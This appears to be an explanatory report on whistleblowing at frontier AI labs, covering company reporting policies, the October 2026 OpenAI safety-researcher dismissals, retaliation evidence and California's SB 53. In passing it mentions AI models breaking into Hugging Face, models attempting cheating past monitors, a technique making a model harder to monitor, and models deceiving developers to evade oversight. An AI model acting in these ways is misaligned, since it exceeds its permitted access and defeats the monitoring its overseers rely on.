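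The engineer should first ask the safety team whether it repeated the important tests. If nobody gives a clear answer, the engineer may decide to make a report.

OpenAI would handle the report differently depending on whether the violation was intentional, which the engineer doesn't know. It lists failure to follow the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it treats an *intentional* violation of a safety policy as misconduct. If someone knowingly skipped the tests, the engineer should get an investigation and an update within 30 days. If the team made an honest mistake, the engineer would get a review with no deadline, though the model would be just as dangerous. It would be sensible to raise both possibilities in the report. The engineer should also mention any law the company may have broken, because breaking an AI safety law is misconduct even if unintentional.

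At Anthropic, the engineer could first ask informally whether the safety framework required tests of the final version. If it did, or if the answer was unclear, the engineer could report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the officer had approved the release, it would be better to report to the president. But the engineer may not know who approved it, and going to the president means alleging that the officer did something wrong.

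Both companies' tools would keep the engineer's name off the report, but its contents could still identify the engineer. If only nine people can see both the test log and the training records, the recipient can infer that the author is probably one of them. The one who asked the safety team about the issue last week is the obvious suspect. Asking informally first is usually a good idea, but it can make the author of a later anonymous report much easier to identify.

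Still, a formal report is useful here. The evidence is two dates in the company's own records, so an investigator could check it in an afternoon. If the engineer is right, the fairly clear remedy is to test the released version and correct the safety report.

### "We are moving too fast"

Even if the company tested the right version and followed all its rules, the engineer might still object that it is building more powerful models faster than anyone can learn to control them.

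An OpenAI employee could report an emerging risk from a new capability as a safety concern, since such risks are on the company's list of examples. But Compliance would look more at how OpenAI made the decision than at whether the decision was right. OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it followed from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

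This rule is reasonable for most decisions. A company with thousands of employees can't reopen its plans whenever one of them is unhappy, and Compliance is in a poor position to overrule the head of research on how quickly to scale up a model. The rule works less well when the decision makers are well informed and willing to take a risk that the engineer considers unacceptable.

The engineer might have more success with a narrower objection, such as the earlier example of a monitoring tool that would miss two hundred cheating attempts a week once the next model was in use. If executives had approved that model without seeing the figure, Compliance would have good grounds to take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. If the executives had seen it and still wanted to go ahead, the policy would be of little further use.

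At Anthropic the engineer would run out of formal options sooner. Anthropic says its anonymous channel is specifically for reporting possible violations of its commitments under the safety framework. In February 2026 the company revised the framework to remove its unconditional promise on risk. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. The engineer can therefore argue that Anthropic should stop, but has no breach to report if it continues.

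The engineer could still use the forum for safety suggestions or approach an executive. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns, including fears of losing control of AI, even if they don't involve a breach of a specific policy. Anthropic may have been referring to the unpublished policy. If so, outsiders can't tell who would handle the engineer's concern or what that person could do about it.

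Employees at Anthropic may also be able to object through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which explain why the company thinks it can continue developing and releasing models. An engineer who found a specific mistake in a report could try to interest a trustee, but a general feeling that the company is going too fast would probably not be enough.

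### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google has a public code of conduct that lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but it hasn't published a detailed whistleblowing policy for Google DeepMind. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute in late 2025, it described internal policies that cover breaches of its safety framework and fears of losing control of AI. It said these policies promise a final outcome within 90 days and allow staff to go to leaders or regulators if Google misses its deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic promise less in their published policies, but only people inside Google can check whether its policies match the description.

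Meta summarises its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy in its code of conduct and keeps the full text internal. By mid-2026 it was also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would eventually reach an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer is probably the executive under the most pressure to release models quickly.

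The latest detailed information about xAI dates from late 2025, before SpaceX bought the company. At that time, xAI reported that its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. The policy allowed anonymous reports but did not specify technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, set deadlines, or list specific forms of prohibited retaliation. It would have covered either of the engineer's complaints only if xAI had broken the law.

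### Rating the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, including whom it protects and whether people who file reports can appeal. The items fall into five categories, and the overall score is the average of the category scores.

| Company | Score out of 10 | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy on breaches of its safety framework |
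| Google | 5.6 | Answers to the Institute's survey |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | Answers to the 2025 survey |

The Institute awards no points for an item when it has no information, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or a secretive company. The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much, and some individual scores look doubtful. OpenAI got 0 on whether anonymous reporters can exchange messages with investigators, although its policy describes this. It got 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. AIWI couldn't find one in the policy, but OpenAI had told the Institute that staff could report to a board member. Swapping these two scores would leave the total unchanged, but both could mislead an employee who wanted to report an executive anonymously.

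A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Karl Koch, one of AIWI's two leaders, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that those dismissals exposed the risks of leaving safety to the companies.

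### Whether staff know and trust the channels

By mid-2025 AIWI, a whistleblower support group, had interviewed current and former lab employees and found that many did not know about, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected a report to bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI didn't publish the number of interviews, and people who talk to such a group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. The interviews also took place before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI rewrote its own.

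AIWI is running a larger study with Coventry University, an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report but had apparently not done so by early December 2026.

The answers will be hard to verify because respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI includes questions that only a real insider should be able to answer. It also promises to collect no metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch fakes. AIWI may have an innocent explanation, but a nervous employee could reasonably want to hear it before responding.

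AIWI advises lab employees to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, so they would account for most of the retaliation even if internal reports carried no extra risk. AIWI notes that about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission had reported internally first. Internal reporting may still be more dangerous, because an employer can't punish someone for a confidential tip that it never hears about. Measuring the difference would require comparing the share of people who suffered retaliation after reporting internally with the share who suffered it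 after reporting only externally.

### Publishing the results

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then evidence of how well those policies work. The Information reports that one company, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published new policies, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full ones by mid-2026.

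No frontier lab appears to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives and how it resolves them. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some information about use of its channel in a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and has committed to monitoring how well it complies with its policy. Other large companies, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

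We would learn little from the total number of reports, because a low number could mean that staff are satisfied or that they are afraid. It would be more useful to know how many people reported anonymously, how long people waited for an answer, how often the company changed something and how many people later complained of retaliation. If a lab received 40 reports in a year and 36 were anonymous, its staff would evidently know about the channel but not trust the company with their names. The Institute also suggests an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

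Labs have a good reason to be careful with these figures. If a company gets only two safety reports in a year, even a short description of one might reveal who wrote it. The company could avoid this by combining figures from several years, or by letting an outside reviewer read the files and publish only the totals.

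## What happens to employees who object?

OpenAI's reporting policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Less than nine months after publishing the current version, the company dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Balesni wrote on X that he believed the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

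### The October 2026 dismissals

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee safety.

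| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Reply in the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | The investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies. He made every effort to follow them as they stood. |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting. She asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
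| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between companies to keep models easy to monitor. Board members and executives knew about this work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason in a meeting and never in writing. He said a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni's account of what the company told him appears in a commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, who help AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers.

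On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. In the letter, the three deny rumours that they leaked this and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They also deny a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI's records could confirm or refute much of this. Wang's requests to IT and her message to the executive should be dated, and Balesni's managers should know what he told them. The letter gives only one side, and its authors had an obvious reason to leave out anything that made them look bad.

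### What OpenAI has and hasn't said

On 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, it posted on X that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI also gave TechCrunch an internal memo from a research leader, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In it, the leader praised the three researchers' safety work and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. If so, the letter may not address all of OpenAI's allegations against them.

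OpenAI has not disclosed what information they mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. It may have good reasons, since describing a secret publicly would reveal it and employers rarely discuss a dismissal in detail when a lawsuit is possible. But OpenAI could name the policies without revealing any secrets, and it did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which ones they were.

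All three researchers had posted on X in September, either calling for labs to pace their development or highlighting safety concerns. The posts alone are a weak explanation for the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and there is no sign that the company dismissed the rest. Korbak and Balesni stood out more for their close contact with outside organisations, which fits both OpenAI's account and their own. The reason Wang reports, however, has nothing to do with evaluators.

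By early December, neither side seemed to have published further evidence, and no outside body appeared to have reviewed the dismissals. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

### When nobody knows the rules

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says the company was developing them during the investigation. Either way, remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but unless the company has told them more than it has told the public, they don't know what to avoid.

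METR might ask an OpenAI safety researcher for the log of an unusual test. Sharing the log is probably fine, but the researcher sees a 1% chance that someone will later call it a breach. If that would lose the researcher $6 million in unvested equity, sending the log has an expected cost of $60,000. Ignoring the request costs the researcher nothing, but METR then misses evidence that OpenAI might have been happy to provide.

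Unclear rules also put OpenAI's secrets at risk if the company is right about the three researchers, because well-meaning staff may disclose something important without realising it. If the researchers are right, the company can punish someone for conduct it accepted a month earlier, and managers can choose whom to punish. The reporting policy's rules on government agencies and the media don't cover METR, which is neither an agency nor a news outlet.

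A strict rule could get more information to evaluators than a vague one, because a researcher with a list of what METR may see, and a person to ask about everything else, would have little reason to hesitate. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the internal memo agreed with the letter's recommendations, so the two sides disagree much less about what should happen next than about what happened in September.

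### Three earlier disputes

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. AIWI reports that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication, and that Google pushed her out. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had not resigned. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before the deadline and had ignored relevant research. He also said Gebru had told Google she would leave unless it met several conditions, including telling her whom it had consulted about the paper.

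Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote at the time that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review. If that was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to an unusual standard. That would undermine the reason Google gave for blocking the paper, though it would not settle whether she resigned.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and researcher Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that it was unclear what the two had leaked. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier, so office politics may have played a part.

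Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with board members. The alleged leak was a planning document on safety, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because of the memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

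This is much like Balesni's account of 2026. Both men said they had removed sensitive details before sharing material with outside experts, and both believed this was normal at OpenAI. If they are right, the company had more than two years to clarify its rules and didn't make them clear enough. If OpenAI is right, it has twice caught safety researchers giving confidential material to outsiders.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues think retaliation would be almost impossible to prove.

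### What would prove retaliation?

In each of these disputes, the employee had objected to something, and the employer gave another reason for the departure. Even if an employee did break a rule, the employer may have enforced it only because that employee was a nuisance.

The best evidence of whether a company retaliated against a critic would be how it treated other employees who did what the critic was fired for. Suppose 40 employees sent documents to an evaluator without approval, and ten of them had criticised the company. If the company fired three of the ten critics and none of the other 30, it probably retaliated. If it fired three of the critics and nine of the others, it fired 30% of each group, and there is no sign of retaliation. Outsiders can't make this comparison because only the company knows about the people it didn't fire.

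Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation, especially for safety staff. Someone whose job is to question risky products may object to one every month, so a dismissal for any reason would come within weeks of an objection. Timing would be stronger evidence in the case of a pre-training engineer who had objected once in three years and lost their job the following week.

In the executive's case, OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible if the male employee complained in writing before she opposed the product, though the company might still have acted on the complaint for the wrong reason. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI mentioned his memo in a meeting, and a record confirming this would be close to proof in his case. An investigator could compare Korbak's messages to METR with those of colleagues who kept their jobs.

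### Leak investigations

Labs have good reasons to look for leakers. A description of a training technique could save a rival months of work, and details of a security flaw could help an attacker. Leaks can also set back safety work, and the three researchers say the article about Astra did. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired for allegedly leaking, wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely.

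OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT to look for employees who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the text of a news story to a version that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The report comes from a single source who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone.

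Matching of this kind can quickly narrow a search. A story might contain facts from three documents that 300, 80 and 50 people can open, but perhaps only six people can open all three. One of the six may be the source, but two employees outside that group could instead have given the reporter different parts of the story.

Employees with wide access are the most likely to come under suspicion, and they often need that access to do safety work. Korbak and Balesni were investigating an incident that involved several teams. A pre-training engineer who read the monitoring team's files to check whether the next run was safe would also be more likely to come under suspicion than a colleague who showed no interest.

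A tool that lets a company search old messages can discourage employees from speaking even if it never catches anyone. An employee who knows about it may avoid writing "I'm worried about this model" to a friend at work, though no policy forbids it.

### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI looked for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies to show insiders what may happen if they speak up. It found more than 70, and by March 2026 it had published 22 that concerned AI safety or frontier AI companies. Six of these had named whistleblowers and 16 had anonymous sources.

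| Named whistleblower | Concern | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack Poulson, Google, 2018 | A censored search engine for China | He resigned after about a month of asking questions internally. Google ended the project. |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of large language models | She lost her job. More than 7,000 people signed a letter of protest, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics. |
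| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from social media | Her evidence influenced laws in the EU and the UK. |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, including of driver-assistance software | His reports contributed to a recall of two million cars. He won two legal cases but remained unemployed. |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | AI risk and the company's exit agreements | OpenAI dropped the threat to his equity, and legislators proposed new protections. |
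| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Violent and sexual output from an image generator | Microsoft changed the product and he kept his job. |

AIWI says in its newsletter that all six whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but its case page lists only external channels for Haugen and for Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories of *A Right to Warn*. The page's claim that most of the named whistleblowers began internally is safer.

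AIWI also reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that nobody noticed would be unlikely to make the list. The consequences for the whistleblowers varied more. According to AIWI, three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability. Krupski received about £10,000 in compensation after Tesla put him under surveillance and penalised him.

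AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 16 anonymous cases related to AI safety, out of 30 cases the organisation tracked from March 2025 to February 2026. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. Most became public through the press. After an anonymous Meta employee gave Reuters a 200-page document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. French police raided xAI's offices days after a newspaper published former employees' warnings about sexual images, but the timing doesn't show that the story caused the raid.

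Several of the 16 cases don't really involve lab employees warning about danger. One relies on a former Pentagon official, another mostly on people who knew about the US government's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a third concerns delays in building data centres. AIWI records how the companies and authorities responded but not what happened to the sources, so we can't tell from its data whether anonymity protected them.

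In one case in the anonymous collection, the critic used his own name. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company for subpoenaing non-profits that had opposed it. He wrote that speaking out was possibly a risk to his whole career. Four months later, OpenAI disbanded the seven-person Mission Alignment team he led and made him the company's chief futurist. The public evidence is consistent with a promotion, a way of sidelining him or an ordinary reorganisation.

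### How common is retaliation?

The best-known figures come from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, including intelligence and energy, rather than from AI companies. Beri and Baker drew them at random from lists of notable whistleblowers by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower organisation.

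| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on their career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to their career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because some facts are missing. The lower number is correct if none of the unclear cases involved the outcome, and the higher number is correct if all of them did.

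Half of the 30 first reported internally and half externally, but at least 83% made their final report externally. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in exposing something. A lab employee therefore can't read these figures as the odds of retaliation for raising a concern. If 1,000 employees at a company object, 40 of their cases become famous, and managers punish 25 of those 40 people, a collection of famous cases will show a retaliation rate of 62.5%. The true rate could be 8.5%, if managers also punish 60 of the other 960, or 72.5%, if they quietly punish 700 of them.

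Quiet punishments go unrecorded, as do objections that succeed quietly. An engineer whose manager stops inviting them to planning meetings may leave for another lab a year later without learning why the invitations stopped.

Public records of individual companies have the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no public reports of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, but this is little evidence that none occurred. It also reported no known new incidents at OpenAI since the summer of 2025, and OpenAI dismissed its safety executive about two months later.

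Punishment can also continue after someone leaves. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, signed a non-disparagement agreement and later criticised the company in a book. A British member of parliament, cited by the Future of Life Institute, says she faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks an order Meta obtained to stop her. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. That is a serious argument if she understood the terms and received something in return, but the agreement still limits what the public can learn from her.

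Some insiders who objected under their own names have kept their jobs. Jones was still at Microsoft when AIWI published his case. AIWI also lists Neel Nanda as a current Google DeepMind employee, almost two years after he signed *A Right to Warn*. These cases get less attention than dismissals, so staff may overestimate the danger of speaking openly.

### The chilling effect

Punishing one employee can have a chilling effect, making others avoid things they are still allowed to do. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

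Kokotajlo made this complaint before these dismissals, telling Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI that can do most things people can). He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained too much influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, some of the reluctance at OpenAI in October 2026 dated back years.

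Mills's November report shows that staff kept talking to outsiders after the three researchers lost their jobs. But her sources were anonymous, and a chilling effect could easily lead people to stop raising objections openly with colleagues and confide in reporters instead. The company would then get more leaks and fewer warnings it could act on.

A pre-training engineer might see less danger in these cases than a safety researcher. The disputes at Google and OpenAI involved a research paper, contact with outsiders, access to someone's email or a complaint from a colleague. None clearly shows a lab firing someone just for asking a manager to delay a training run. But an engineer who wanted METR's opinion on the monitoring would have good reason to be nervous, because Korbak had the job of talking to METR and says he was fired for how he did it.

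METR could look for a chilling effect by comparing how quickly and fully OpenAI's staff answered its questions before and after October. OpenAI could count how many people raise problems in its internal safety discussions each month. A fall in either would be a warning sign, although a new approval process could also slow the answers to METR. It would help to ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves since the dismissals, and why.

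## When does the law protect an employee who warns of danger?

A lab that fires someone for warning of danger may not be breaking any law. Almost everywhere in the United States, employment is "at will", so an employer can dismiss people for any reason or none unless a specific law forbids it. Whistleblower laws make some exceptions, but most of these laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company can build a dangerous AI model legally.

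Sayidali and colleagues illustrate a gap in whistleblower protection with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Suppose an employee had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government staff. Private-sector workers generally have federal protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, so it is unclear whether any law would have protected this employee.

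The gap may be smaller than it looks, because existing laws may already forbid some of this behaviour. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit from November 2026, California's Attorney General uses old laws on unfair competition and public nuisance to accuse OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. If the courts accept this argument, an employee who reports careless testing may be reporting something unlawful even if it isn't a crime, which is enough for most whistleblower laws.

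### Securities law

The best-known federal protections are for people who report fraud against investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays successful tipsters 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements in 2024, but AIWI knows of no resulting public action.

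According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the SEC has since put less emphasis on enforcing the rule, and its total awards to whistleblowers fell steeply, to $60 million in its 2025 financial year.

Federal protection can also depend on whom an employee tells first. Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and lost his job. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

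The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who internally report fraud against shareholders, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. Anthropic's stock listing therefore gave its staff a protection that OpenAI's staff lack. If an Anthropic engineer tells a manager that the company has misled shareholders about its safety tests, Sarbanes-Oxley should apply. An OpenAI engineer with the same complaint would need to report it to the SEC to get comparable federal protection.

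Neither law gives employees much protection if the company has been honest with investors. If a lab accurately described a grave risk in its securities filings and then took it, an employee who warned of the danger could have little protection under either law.

### Whom California's AI law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects some lab employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

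The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the company's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

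- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A pre-training engineer who fears the next model will get out of control is worried about the third of these. The word "specific" may be a bigger obstacle. A general belief that the lab is moving too fast probably wouldn't be specific enough, but a calculation showing that the monitoring would miss hundreds of hacking attempts might be.

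The engineer must also be a "covered employee", which the California Legislature defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by loss of control of a model, and injury or property damage caused by theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely.

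The protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law therefore covers only people with some responsibility for these risks. An evaluator who tests models for hacking ability should qualify, while a salesperson almost certainly wouldn't. The engineer's case is less clear. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of weights. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks.

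The courts may have to settle when the law protects an employee who warns of danger. Until they do, an engineer who has to approve the monitoring before each training run has a much better claim than one who is worried about the monitoring but has no duty to approve it, so an engineer's legal protection could depend on a job description that the company wrote.

### Whom to tell, and what a court can do

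SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to private organisations such as METR.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and Representative Greg Casar said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for something they had told a manager.

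Labs with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The lab must give the employee monthly updates on the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. OpenAI's published policy sets no deadline for updates on safety concerns, but a covered employee who reports a danger of this kind through the anonymous channel has a legal right to monthly updates.

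The Institute for Law and AI points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel but need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation, so a good-faith report may leave them unprotected. SB 53 also doesn't explicitly prohibit companies from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report.

The burden of proof favours an employee who sues. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. If a court thinks it 60% likely that a report contributed to a dismissal, and also 60% likely that the company would have fired the person regardless, the employee should win, because 60% is enough to meet the employee's burden but not the company's.

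A court can also order a lab to stop retaliating while the case continues. Because a lawsuit may take years, such an order could be valuable to someone with $6 million in unvested equity. In deciding whether to issue one, the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

Lawyers disagree about whether covered employees can get damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that these employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts more litigation as a result. The new whistleblower section mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages, though it preserves remedies under other state laws. People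 who report illegal conduct can rely on those laws, so the uncertainty is greatest for a covered employee who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### What everyone else can report

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers every job. It protects employees who report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe, even mistakenly, that someone has broken a law or regulation.

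SB 53 makes this older law much more useful at AI labs because it creates new legal duties. A large lab must publish and follow a safety framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee in sales, recruiting or pre-training can report a breach of any of these duties.

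The engineer who found that the safety team had tested the wrong version of a model could tell the Attorney General and have legal protection if the lab's framework required tests of the final version, or if its public report was misleading about which version it had tested. The engineer who thinks the lab is moving too fast would have nothing to report under this law if the lab had kept its promises.

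A lab that promises less in its safety framework leaves its staff with fewer violations to report. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring a lab that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Neither California law clearly covers contractors, though the Institute for Law and AI thinks someone who works full-time for one lab on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The institute also doubts the penalties will deter a large lab. California's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for retaliation, while breaking SB 53's rules on safety frameworks can cost a lab up to $1 million.

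### The argument over who should qualify

SB 53 originally covered many more people. The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts included contractors, board members and every employee, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this coverage. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, later said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. A panel of experts convened by the governor had recommended in June that the state protect all employees, contractors and third parties.

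Critics point out that other dangerous industries have broader laws. In aviation, car manufacturing and rail, any employee or contractor can report any safety hazard. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported the early draft, said a whistleblower at an AI lab would need "a crystal ball" to predict enough damage to qualify.

The Institute for Law and AI makes a similar complaint about the threshold. A risk that a model will kill 49 people doesn't meet the threshold, nor does a risk that it will kill hundreds in separate incidents. New York's law, by comparison, can cover significant harm to one person.

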